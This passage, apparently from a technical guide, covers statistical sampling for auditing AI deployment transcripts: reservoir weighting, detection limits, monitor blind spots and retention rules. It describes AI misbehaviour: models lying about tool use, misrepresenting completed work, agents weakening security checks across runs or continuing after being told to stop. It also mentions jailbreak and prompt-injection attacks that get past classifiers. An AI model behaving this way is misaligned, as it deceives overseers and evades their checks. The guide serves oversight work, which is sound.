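The same formula works for unequal weights. A weighted reservoir contains an example of the failure if at least one affected transcript has a key below the threshold t. By the alarm-clock argument, the smallest key among the affected transcripts has an exponential distribution whose rate is their total weight, so it falls below t with probability 1 − exp(−total weight × t). When the inclusion probabilities are small, total weight × t is approximately the expected number of affected transcripts in the reservoir.

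All 1,000 cases of failure B have a weight of 1, so steeper weights make the failure harder to find. The next part explains the table's last column, which gives the number of low-scored cases that an auditor can rule out after finding none.

| Weight ratio, high to low | Expected cases of B | Chance of at least one | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 1 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 54% | 3,900 |
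| 50 | 0.67 | 49% | 4,400 |
| 891 | 0.11 | 10% | 28,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 145,000 |

Failure B is an extreme case, because the classifier misses every instance. A classifier that misses most instances of a failure can still make it much easier to find. Weighting improves the chance of detection whenever the affected transcripts have a higher average weight than the whole stream, whose average is 1.49 in the running example. If 10 of the 1,000 cases of failure B scored high, the weighted reservoir would have the same 63% chance of including one as the uniform reservoir. If 50 scored high, its chance would be 90%.

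A good score greatly reduces the number of places needed. For a 95% chance of including at least one case of failure A, uniform sampling needs 15,000 places, while sampling with weights of 50 to 1 needs about 500. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* gives a similar comparison for farms after an epidemic. If inspectors knew each farm's probability of undiscovered infection, they would need to visit 184 farms for a 95% chance of detection, compared with 945 chosen at random.

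Sampling more heavily where failures are expected makes failures elsewhere easier to miss. In an example from Cameron and colleagues, a country can test ten herds for a cattle virus that is ten times as likely to enter through a border zone of 20 farms as through the other 1,000. Testing five herds in each area detects 22% of first infections, compared with 0.93% for ten herds chosen at random. But if an infection starts outside the border zone, splitting the tests this way lowers the chance of detecting it from 0.93% to about 0.5%.

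### What finding nothing can rule out

Suppose reviewers read k transcripts from a uniform sample and find no failure. If the true rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^k, and the rates worth ruling out are those that make it less than 5%. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), as *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) sets out. Because exp(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, this is close to

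3/k.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n when n random observations contain no case of it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication. For 10,000 transcripts the limit is 0.03%, or 3,000 cases in the month. Failure B has only 1,000 cases in the month, so an auditor who finds none in the sample can't conclude much.

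The rule supports a conclusion in only one direction. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European guide to disease surveillance, points out that if every test is negative, investigators can conclude that the disease is rarer than their chosen threshold, but one positive test doesn't show that it is more common than that.

With unequal weights, the limit is three times the largest correction factor. Each affected transcript has at least the lowest inclusion probability in the stream, so if the number of cases exceeded this limit, the expected number found would exceed 3 and the chance of finding none would be below 5%. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) proposes an interval for weighted surveys that gives the same one-sided limit when the sample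 holds no cases.

In the running example, each low-scored transcript represents about 1,480 transcripts, which gives the limit of 4,400. A high-scored transcript represents only 30, so if the auditor had good reason to think that every case would score high, the limit would be about 90. An auditor who finds nothing should report both limits. At a ratio of 5,000, the defensive mixture from the previous section, with a λ of 0.2, would cut the limit from 145,000 to about 13,500.

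Reweighting can't help here because it multiplies the cases in the sample by their correction factors, and there are no cases to multiply. The width of the usual confidence interval is also estimated from those cases, so it shrinks to zero, as it did earlier for failure B. The R Documentation page for *svyciprop*, a function in the statistical programming language R, lists seven interval methods for survey data and warns that none of them works when the observed proportion is exactly 0.

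Two of the intervals that Bayer and colleagues compare with their own use an effective sample size. When the sample holds no cases, these methods use the actual number of people sampled instead. This avoids an error but treats a weighted sample as if it were uniform, which is almost as bad. At a ratio of 5,000, an auditor who did the same would report a one-sided upper limit of about 3,000 cases, when the data allow up to 145,000.

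All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise half, the expected number found halves and the limit doubles. For this reason, the formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* include the sensitivity of the diagnostic test.

### OpenAI's WildChat study

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could find a model's failures without access to private traffic. They applied the Deployment Simulation method described earlier to about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and five OpenAI models, and had a language model judge the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. One case in a sample this size is a rate of 0.001%. A failure with a rate of 0.003% would appear three times on average, so the sample has a 95% chance of containing it at least once.

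The public sample predicted failure rates in production moderately well. For 95% of the predictions, the real rate was within a factor of 11 of the predicted one. Failure rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the predictions are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to show whether a failure's rate has doubled.

The predictions were much worse for six categories connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting what the model had completed. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. Their average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, is only 3.6, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. A few extreme cases probably account for much of the 37-fold difference.

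The likely reason is that WildChat contains few of the situations where agentic failures occur. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The 0.003% figure therefore applies to conversations like these. Sampling ten times as many conversations would lower it to 0.0003%, but would still show little about an agent that works for hours in a company's code. The public sample did reveal one tool-related failure, GPT-5.1's tendency to use web search as a calculator, at a rate similar to the real one.

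### New kinds of failure

Reviewers may need only one case in the sample to recognize a failure they are looking for, but several to notice a pattern that nobody has described. When Williams and colleagues searched for new kinds of misalignment in GPT-5.4's traffic, they assumed their automated audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them.

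Under these assumptions, a failure has to appear about 20 times on average instead of 3. With about 700,000 conversations, that is a rate of 0.0029%. The audit found nothing new. In the running example's uniform reservoir, a failure would have to occur in 20,000 of the 10 million transcripts to meet the same standard, 20 times as many as failure B.

The assumption that ten cases are enough has had little testing. Williams and colleagues know of only one new misalignment in the period they studied, the calculator habit. They say their audit would have found it before release, but it was a fairly common failure. They also note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the detection formula, the chance of it appearing is just under 10%.

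A risk score adds to the difficulty because it usually reflects failures its developers already knew about. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes such blind spots as dependent on the rules covered in the classifier's training. The researchers added ten families of harm, one at a time, to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier. An extra monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median attack rate of 11.5%. Failure B makes up 0.01% of the stream, so it would probably never set off an alarm that depends on such a large surge.

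*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports the same weakness in a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production. The guardrail let through requests for help running gambling operations, a subject its training had not covered. The requests were worded normally, so filters that look for strange phrasing also missed them.

General-purpose models may handle new rules better than specialised classifiers. *SafeVision* (2025) compared image classifiers on eight categories outside its training set, including gambling and cults, after giving each model a written policy and four examples. The two specialised competitors did much worse than the general models. This is a reason to have a general language model produce the risk score, with instructions the auditor can change, but those instructions still have to describe the failure.

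### Unfamiliar settings and languages

A classifier can also fail when a known kind of harm appears in a new setting. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured Llama Guard 3 on ordinary harmful content and on AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads text containing hidden instructions meant to hijack it.

| | Violations missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Collected examples of harmful content | 15% | 9% |
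| AgentDojo attacks | 46% | 10% |

The language models used as judges also performed unevenly. On the part of AgentDojo based on the messaging service Slack, the probability that a judge scored an attack above a harmless task ranged from 44%, worse than guessing, to 84%. That part contains only five attacks, and the judges were small models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do. But they show that an auditor should test a scorer on the kind of traffic it will score.

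The false alarms matter more for detection than the missed cases. Missing 46% of cases would not be a serious problem, because the other 54% would still get a high weight. But suppose a scorer flagged 10% of the running example's stream instead of 1%, again with a weight of 50. A failure with 1,000 cases, 540 of them flagged, would still appear in the reservoir between four and five times on average. For failure B, which has no flagged cases, the chance of detection would fall from 49% to 16%, because false alarms would fill most of the reservoir.

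Language can have a similar effect. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for chats and agents, warns that errors may fall unfairly on users whose language or context differs from the training data, but gives no figures. An auditor can look for signs of this by comparing scores across languages. If 1% of English conversations score high but only 0.1% of Vietnamese ones do, either the Vietnamese conversations are safer or the scorer works badly in Vietnamese. The auditor can find out which by reading low-scored Vietnamese transcripts.

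### Subtle failures

Many safety classifiers look for harmful requests, which are easier to recognise than a harmful or dishonest reply to an ordinary one. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) makes a related claim in its title. If that claim holds for the monitor that sets the weights, the sample will fill up with refusals, in which the model behaved as intended, and transcripts in which the model wrongly complied will get no extra weight.

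The paper also shows how much a classifier's performance can depend on its training data. For comparison, the researchers trained one version on harmful requests and on safe requests that contained alarming words, but on no ordinary harmless text. This version gave 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score near the maximum, so the cut-off had to be so high that the classifier caught only 40% of harmful requests, and 18% in outside data.

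Some failures barely show in the text the user sees. A model that conceals its uncertainty may give a confident, well-written answer, and the only evidence may be in its written reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside auditor who never receives the reasoning should therefore expect a risk score to work poorly for this failure, even if it works well for others.

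### Failures spread over several transcripts

Each part of a harmful project can look innocent. A user might split a forbidden request over several conversations, or an agent might weaken a security check in one run and exploit the weakness in another. A classifier that reads one transcript at a time can't recognise this, and sampling makes the problem worse because it separates related transcripts.

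Suppose reviewers can spot a failure only by reading two transcripts side by side, and the stream contains 1,000 such pairs. A uniform reservoir has a one-in-a-million chance of holding both transcripts from any given pair, and a 0.1% chance of holding at least one complete pair.

The auditor can solve this by sampling accounts instead of transcripts. If every account has ten transcripts, the 10,000 places hold 1,000 whole accounts, and each account has a one in a thousand chance of being selected. If each pair is in a different account, the chance of finding at least one complete pair is 63%. In practice accounts vary in size, so the auditor would need to limit the sample by total size, using the rule for byte limits described earlier.

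Sampling whole accounts makes failures that cluster in a few accounts harder to find. If the 1,000 cases of failure B came from only 100 accounts, the chance of finding one would fall from 63% to about 10%. Reviewers would also learn far more about each person whose account they read. It seems better to use part of the storage for whole accounts, mainly those that run agents, and the rest for single transcripts.

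### Remedies and their cost in places

The reservoir has a fixed number of places, so any remedy for the score's blind spots leaves fewer places for the failures it can detect. Relying on the score alone is also risky. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, warns that very selective rules can leave a small platform with nothing sampled. A reservoir avoids this because it is always full, but steep weights can fill it with false alarms.

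The simplest remedy is a uniform reserve, a separate part of the storage in which every transcript has the same chance of being kept. If the reserve takes half of the 10,000 places, it holds 0.5 cases of failure B on average, and the weighted half holds another 0.34. This raises the chance of storing at least one case from 49% to 57%. The expected number of cases of failure A falls from 60 to 31, which is still plenty. A reserve of 1,000 places would raise the chance for failure B only to 51%.

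With weights of 50 to 1, a reserve raises the chance only modestly, to 57%. With weights of 5,000 to 1, setting aside half the places raises it from 2% to 40%. An auditor could get the same 57% without a reserve by lowering the weight ratio from 50 to about 21, since mixing a uniform sample with a weighted one amounts to using flatter weights. But a separate reserve doesn't depend on the score, so it still works if the scorer breaks down or a developer exploits the scorer's blind spots. The auditor can also analyse it without knowing any weights.

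Quotas by category take fewer places when the auditor can guess where the blind spot is. Suppose Vietnamese conversations make up 1% of the stream, none of them scores high, and the auditor gives them their own uniform reservoir of 500 places. If failure B occurs only in Vietnamese, that reservoir holds five cases on average, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. If failure B occurs only in other languages, the chance falls from 49% to 48%. But 20 quotas of this size would take all the places.

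Selection within each category has to be random, whereas survey quotas are often filled with whoever is available. The national antibody survey that Bayer and colleagues analyse filled its quotas from volunteers, so its researchers had to use a second survey to approximate the selection probabilities. An auditor who runs a reservoir for each category knows these probabilities exactly.

Sampling for diversity forms categories without naming them in advance. Software turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar transcripts into clusters, and gives each cluster the same number of places in the sample. Small clusters then get a larger share of the sample than of the stream. Suppose 2,000 clusters get one place each, and the other 8,000 places are still filled by weighted sampling. If failure B accounts for 1,000 of the 1,250 transcripts in one cluster,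 that cluster's place has an 80% chance of holding a case, and the whole sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. If the failure is spread evenly over all the clusters, the chance for the whole sample falls to 52%.

The clusters have to exist before the transcripts arrive, so in a stream the auditor would use last month's clusters. The software should also draw at random within each cluster, instead of picking the most typical or the strangest member, so that every transcript could be selected.

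*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a Sangfor system that looks for novel conversations instead. The system measures how far each conversation is in meaning from the guardrail's training data, and keeps it if that distance is above the 99th percentile of distances within the training data. It then clusters the conversations it kept, and staff decide whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. Once the guardrail has learned a category, the system stops treating it as new.

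An auditor could use such a distance as a second risk score. Suppose the auditor used it to pick out 100,000 transcripts that the classifier had scored low, and gave them a weight of 50 too. The reservoir would hold about 25 cases of failure B if these transcripts included all of them, but the chance of finding the failure would drop to 40% if they included none. This method is better at finding unfamiliar subjects than subtle failures, because a false claim to have run a test can occur in an ordinary coding session.

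| Use of the 10,000 places | Places for the remedy | Chance of finding B if the guess is right | Chance if it is wrong | Cases of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 50 to 1 only | 0 | 49% | 49% | 60 |
| Uniform reserve | 5,000 | 57% | 57% | 31 |
| Quota for one small category | 500 | over 99% | 48% | 57 |
| One place for each of 2,000 clusters | 2,000 | 88% | 52% | 48 |
| Extra weight for novelty | about 2,500 | nearly 100% | 40% | 45 |
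| Uniform sampling only | 10,000 | 63% | 63% | 2 |

The reserve has the weakest figures of these remedies, but it is the only one that doesn't require a guess about the failure. The auditor should set the reserve's size first, then assign a few hundred places to each suspected blind spot. With 10,000 places, no method that ignores the content of transcripts can have more than a 63% chance of finding failure B in one month. Raising that chance to 95% without any clue to where the failure is would take a uniform sample of 30,000 transcripts and about 18 reviewers.

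## Keeping the sample useful as the stream goes on

The running example covers one month, but the system keeps producing transcripts after that. If the auditor never resets the reservoir, it represents everything seen so far, so each month's share of it shrinks. After twelve equal months, about 833 of the 10,000 transcripts come from any given month. The chance that the reservoir holds a case of failure B from that month has fallen from 49% to about 5%, and the expected number of cases of failure A from that month has fallen from 60 to 5.

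This dilution doesn't hurt estimates for the whole year. The estimated annual total for failure A has a standard deviation of about 7,100, or 30% of the true 24,000, the same relative precision as the reservoir gave for one month. But an estimate for a single month now has a standard deviation of about 2,050, larger than the true total of 2,000. If a model update in December doubled failure A, the reservoir would hold about 65 cases at the end of the year instead of 60, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect a change.

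Splitting the 10,000 places into twelve monthly reservoirs of 833 leaves the chance of holding a case of failure B from a given month at about 5%, because each month's threshold is about the same as the threshold for the whole year. With weights of 50 to 1, the sample holds about 0.67 cases of failure B on average, however the auditor divides the places over time. To improve the chance of finding a case from a particular month, the auditor needs to store more records or cover a shorter period.

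### Monthly reservoirs, sliding windows and time decay

The simplest way to use more storage is to start a new reservoir of 10,000 places each month and keep the old ones. After a year, the twelve reservoirs hold 120,000 transcripts, which take up about 1 gigabyte if they are chats and 1.2 terabytes if they are agent runs of the maximum length. Six reviewers can still read each month's sample as it closes. The auditor adds up the monthly estimates to estimate the annual total. The monthly errors are independent, so the standard deviation of the annual estimate for failure A is about 2,040, or 9% of the total.

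If storage runs short, the auditor can cut each older month's sample to the 1,000 transcripts with the smallest keys. If the auditor instead kept the transcripts that looked most interesting, the inclusion probabilities would be wrong.

A sliding window covers a fixed stretch of recent time, such as the last 30 days. When a transcript in the sample expires, the one that should replace it arrived earlier and wasn't selected then. The sampler therefore has to store some transcripts that are not yet in the sample, in addition to the reservoir.

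1. Give each arriving transcript a key, as usual, and store it.
2. Discard a stored transcript once m + 1 later ones have smaller keys. It can never again be among the m + 1 smallest.
3. Delete every transcript that is older than the window.
4. When the auditor looks, the m smallest keys form the sample, and the next smallest is the threshold.

For a window of 10 million transcripts and a sample of 10,000, this means storing about 79,000 transcripts at any time. Keeping 30 daily reservoirs of 333 transcripts each, and dropping the oldest every day, takes less storage. The window then moves in steps of a day, which is precise enough for most audits.

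With time decay, old transcripts gradually become less likely to stay in the sample. Efraimidis points out that the sampler can favour recent items by giving each new one a higher weight, which has the same effect as lowering the weights of everything already in the reservoir. Charu Aggarwal's 2006 method for favouring recent items is a special case of Chao's algorithm. The procedure with the Efraimidis–Spirakis algorithm is as follows.

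1. Choose a half-life h, such as one month.
2. Multiply the weight of a transcript that arrives at time T by 2^(T/h), and compute its key from the result.
3. Run the algorithm as before, and store the multiplied weight.
4. Before the weights become too large for the computer, divide them all by one number and multiply all the keys and the threshold by the same number. This changes neither the sample nor the inclusion probabilities.

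With a half-life of one month, transcripts from the newest month fill half the places, those from the month before fill a quarter, and so on. Reweighting still works, but very old transcripts get enormous correction factors. A low-scored transcript from nearly a year ago would count as about 6 million transcripts, so the auditor shouldn't use this sample to estimate annual totals.

The table compares the designs at the end of the twelfth month.

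| Design | Transcripts stored | Chance of holding B from the newest month | Chance of holding B from the oldest month | Cases of A from the newest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reservoir for the year | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 5 |
| Twelve reservoirs of 833 | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 5 |
| Twelve reservoirs of 10,000 | 120,000 | 49% | 49% | 60 |
| 10,000 places for the newest month, 1,000 for each older one | 21,000 | 49% | 6% | 60 |
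| Sliding window of one month | 79,000 | 49% | 0 | 60 |
| 30 daily reservoirs of 333 | 10,000 | 49% | 0 | 60 |
| Time decay, half-life one month | 10,000 | 29% | 0.02% | 30 |

Full-size monthly reservoirs are best for tracking trends because every month gets the same number of places even if traffic triples, but they still detect only large changes. If failure A doubled from one month to the next, the difference between the two estimates would average 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,020.

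Daily reservoirs suit investigating recent incidents, because an auditor can go straight to the days when a problem happened. For a long-term record, monthly reservoirs that the auditor thins as they age are best. Time decay is useful to an auditor who can keep only one sample and mostly asks about the last few weeks. A single reservoir without decay makes sense only for questions about the whole period, such as the average failure rate over a model's lifetime.

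### Eviction and snapshots

When a new transcript replaces an old one, the old one is permanently deleted. In a reservoir that has run since January, about half the transcripts present at the end of March will be gone by the end of June, and three-quarters by the end of December. This eviction is random and doesn't bias the estimates, but a transcript the auditor could have read in March may no longer exist in June, when somebody wants to check a finding or ask a new question.

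The auditor prevents this by taking a snapshot of the reservoir at the end of each month, including its weights, keys, threshold and counts. Neighbouring snapshots share many transcripts, so twelve of them contain only about 31,000 different ones. This saves storage, but the number of new transcripts for reviewers to read falls from 10,000 in January to 833 in December.

To look for trends, the auditor should compare transcripts by arrival time rather than compare two snapshots. Both snapshots go back to January, so if the rate of failure A doubled in June, its rate in the June snapshot would be only about 17% higher than in the May one.

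Once reviewers have labeled the March sample, auditors can recompute the March estimate years later from the labels and inclusion probabilities, even if the text has been deleted. But the labels cover only what the reviewers were looking for, so if nobody had described failure B in March, auditors can't tell from the labels whether it was there.

### A separate store for confirmed failures

An auditor will want to keep every confirmed failure to show the developer, test a repair or train the next classifier. The auditor should copy these transcripts to a separate store that is protected from eviction and leave the originals in the reservoir, because removing them would make the estimated failure rate too low.

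Estimates must also be based only on the reservoir, not on the store. Suppose reviewers read the new transcripts in each monthly snapshot and save every case of failure A. By December they have saved about 186 cases, of which 60 are still in the reservoir. An auditor who added the evicted cases back into the sample, and corrected them all with the December threshold, would estimate about 74,000 cases for the year instead of 24,000.

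The auditor can still use the evicted cases if the estimate accounts for how they were selected. A case that arrived in March and was in the March snapshot should count as one divided by its inclusion probability at the March threshold. Doing the same for every month's new arrivals gives an unbiased annual total that uses all 186 cases. Failures that reached the store through user complaints or alerts have no known inclusion probability, so the auditor has to leave them out of the estimate.

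### New scorers

Old transcripts remain usable after the scorer changes if the auditor recorded the weight each one had when it entered the reservoir. But the change can upset how a long-running reservoir divides its places between months. If a new classifier flags 10% of transcripts in December instead of 1%, and flagged transcripts still get a weight of 50, December takes about 26% of the year's places instead of 8%. The estimates remain unbiased, but every earlier month loses about a fifth of its transcripts. The auditor can avoid this by closing the reservoir and starting a new one whenever the scorer changes.

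An auditor can also run a new scorer on the stored transcripts and reweight the results to estimate how much of last year's traffic the scorer would have flagged.

A new scorer can't recover transcripts that the sampler has already discarded. Suppose a classifier that recognises failure B becomes available at the end of the year. Even twelve full-size monthly reservoirs would hold only about 8 of the 12,000 cases that passed through the stream. If the developer still has the last 30 days of raw transcripts, the auditor can rescore them and find about 1,000 cases.

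### Scores that arrive too late

A scorer that works well can still give a failure a low score if the evidence appears after the draw. A conversation may look harmless until its tenth message. Suppose the sampler scores each conversation after the first reply, and half of the 1,800 recognisable cases of failure A look harmless at that point. The reservoir then holds about 31 of these cases instead of 60, and the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 590 to about 1,290.

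The auditor can wait for conversations to finish before drawing the sample. In the running example, holding all chats for a day requires a buffer of about 2.7 gigabytes, and holding them for 30 days requires about 80 gigabytes. Agent runs of the maximum length would need 100 terabytes for 30 days, so the auditor may have to use a shorter delay for them.

With a buffer, the sampler can also update a score. If it computes the random number U from the transcript's identifier, a higher weight gives a smaller key from the same U, and a rejected transcript may enter the sample. This is valid only if the sampler can still retrieve the transcripts it rejected. If they are gone and the auditor still raises the weights of the surviving ones, a transcript that should count as 1,480 transcripts will count as 30.

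Some failures and attacks are visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same prompt in hundreds of slightly different wordings, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers who had agreements that it would store nothing. Fable 5 shares a model with Mythos 5, so the rule covers it too.

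OpenAI has chosen a different solution to the same problem. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's servers, or in OpenAI's storage under keys that the customer controls. One risk it names is an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor at OpenAI could not read any transcripts, flagged or not. For the sampling frame to include this traffic, the customer would have to run the reservoir and the review itself, and share the labels and inclusion probabilities.

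### Deletion by users

If users delete conversations before reviewers read them, the sample has missing data. The effect depends on which conversations users delete. Suppose that they delete 5% of ordinary transcripts but 30% of those with failure A, perhaps because the failure embarrassed them. The estimate for failure A then averages 1,400 instead of 2,000, and nothing in the remaining sample reveals the gap. (A developer might also delete transcripts to hide failures, which a later section covers.)

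The auditor shouldn't fill the place of a deleted transcript with the next one that arrives, because this would favour recent traffic. As with a limit in bytes, only a transcript with a key below the threshold may enter. If deletion doesn't depend on the random keys, the remaining transcripts are then a valid sample of the conversations users haven't deleted.

If privacy law allows it, it helps to record the date and old risk score of each deleted transcript without keeping the text. The auditor can then see whether high-scored transcripts are deleted more often than low-scored ones, and adjust the estimate within each score range. This doesn't help if users delete failures more often than other transcripts with the same score. Assuming that every deleted transcript contained the failure gives an estimate too high to be useful. If users deleted 5% of the low-scored transcripts in the sample,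 for example, those alone would represent nearly 500,000 cases.

The best protection against user deletions is to read transcripts soon after they arrive. There is little public evidence on how much users delete. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, but these are requests, not conversations, so the figure doesn't show what share of traffic was deleted.

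### How long developers keep transcripts

The periods in the table come mainly from the developers' own pages. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the periods for ChatGPT, and its developer documentation gives those for the API, which lets other companies' software use the models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumers, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers businesses. Google's *Gemini* gives the default for the Gemini app. A page by Google (2025) gives the exceptions, and an automated check by Terms.Law (2026) found the same periods in June 2026.

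| Traffic | Usual period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | longer if already de-identified, or for legal or security reasons |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | up to 30 days | kept as saved chats if the user saves them |
| OpenAI API, abuse-monitoring logs | up to 30 days | no customer content for approved customers, with some exceptions |
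| Claude, consumer chats | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Claude API | up to 30 days | up to 2 years if flagged; nothing under some agreements |
| Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes it | up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat; 72 hours if the user turns saving off |

An auditor has about a month to sample API traffic. After that, most of what remains was kept because a classifier flagged it. Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven, so somebody who investigates the spring's API traffic in the autumn will find little more than flagged content and scores, which aren't enough to calculate a failure rate.

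The Gemini exception has a similar effect. Google can keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers have seen them, even if the user deletes them, so which of the oldest chats survive depends on how Google chose chats for review. If it chose them partly by risk, an auditor would need the selection probabilities to use those chats.

OpenAI's documentation describes an arrangement closer to what an auditor needs. For the Decisions API endpoint, under a setting that keeps content away from human reviewers, OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. The documentation doesn't explain how OpenAI draws the sample. If the selection probabilities were known, automated reviewers could use the sample to estimate how many failures the classifiers miss.

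Legal disputes can change these periods with little warning. For example, a court order in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI suspended some deletions. An auditor who compares months before and during such an order should check whether the failure rate rose or whether fewer records of failures were deleted.

### Log-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some operators to keep logs for longer. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such a system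 in their work.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the three articles without changing their wording.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the EU product laws in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

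A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change. The amendment also lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for products covered by safety laws that give equivalent protection.

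Even where the duties apply, an auditor may not get transcripts. The Act requires logs of events relevant to risks and monitoring, which could consist of times, error codes and tool calls without any of the conversation. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the input data for searches that led to a match, but need not include it for searches that found nothing. An auditor could use them to study false matches, but not to estimate how often the system fails to recognise somebody.

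The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. If API transcripts are deleted after 30 days, an order that arrives in June can preserve most of May's transcripts, but March's will already be gone.

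## Reviewing the stored transcripts and allowing for wrong labels

If many of the 10,000 stored transcripts are long agent runs, the six reviewers may have time for only 1,000. The 1,000 with the smallest keys form a valid sample, but that choice relies entirely on the original risk score. By the time the review starts, the auditor may know more, for instance because a slower, better language model has read the whole reservoir.

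### Drawing a second sample from the reservoir

The auditor uses what they have learned to give each stored transcript a new probability q, then draws at random again. A transcript reaches a reviewer only if the reservoir kept it, with probability p, and the second draw picked it, with probability q. Its overall inclusion probability is p × q, so it counts as 1/(p × q) transcripts in the reweighted estimate. Averaged over the second draw, this estimate equals the one the auditor would get from reading the whole reservoir. The auditor can base q on anything in the stored transcripts, as long as q is never zero and the draw uses fresh random numbers.

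Suppose the language model flags 200 of the 10,000 stored transcripts and catches 95% of the cases of failure A at every risk score. Reviewers read all 200, for which q is 1, and a random 800 of the other 9,800, for which q is about 8%.

| Transcripts read | Standard deviation for failure A |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 590 |
| The 1,000 with the smallest keys | 1,870 |
| 200 flagged and 800 others | 740 |

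The second sample gives nearly the same precision as a full reading with a tenth of the work. The unflagged transcripts still matter because a low-scored one now counts as about 18,000 transcripts.

### Reading the highest scores first

If reviewers work down from the highest scores and run out of time, q is zero for everything they didn't reach. In the running example, reviewers who stop after the 3,320 high-scored transcripts learn nothing about the rest. An auditor who multiplied their results by 10,000/3,320 to allow for the unread transcripts would report about 5,400 cases of failure A instead of 2,000, and no cases of failure B.

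Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study service transcripts that a language model scores and people check selectively. They prove that if the scores influence which cases people check, a plain average of the checked cases can stay biased even with unlimited checks. To correct this, they give every case a known, nonzero probability of being checked and reweight the checked cases accordingly.

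If reviewers read the transcripts in key order, smallest first, those they have read are a valid sample whenever time runs out. They can still read urgent transcripts first if the auditor decides in advance what counts as urgent and they finish that group. The auditor then treats the rest as a separate sample, which reviewers read in key order.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Reading transcripts in key order keeps an estimate valid if reviewers stop because they run out of time, but not if they stop because of what they found. Suppose they read high-scored transcripts until they find a case of failure A, then report one divided by the number read. The true rate in this group is 1.8%, but the reported rates average 7.4%, because an early find ends the count while the number read is still small. If the auditor instead computes a 95% interval every evening and stops once it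 excludes the rate a developer promised, each evening adds another chance of falsely accusing the developer.

Election officials have a similar problem when they check machine counts by hand. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) explains that most state laws told officials to count a fixed percentage of precincts and stop, with no sound rule for when discrepancies called for more counting. If a full hand count would change the outcome, a risk-limiting audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of leading to one. Officials count a random sample, measure how strongly it supports the reported outcome, and keep counting until the evidence is strong or they have counted every ballot. Hall and colleagues ran what they believed were the first four such audits, in three California counties in 2008.

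*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to company accounts. A company reports a list of transactions, and checking a transaction shows what fraction of its value is misstated. The auditor wants to estimate the misstated share of the total value to a chosen precision, with as few checks as possible.

The method uses a confidence sequence, an interval that the auditor recomputes after every check. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, so the auditor can stop at any point and for any reason. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for a single sample size chosen in advance.

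### The confidence sequence as betting

For each possible value m of the misstated share, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that m is not the true share.

1. Draw a record at random, with known chances, from those nobody has checked yet.
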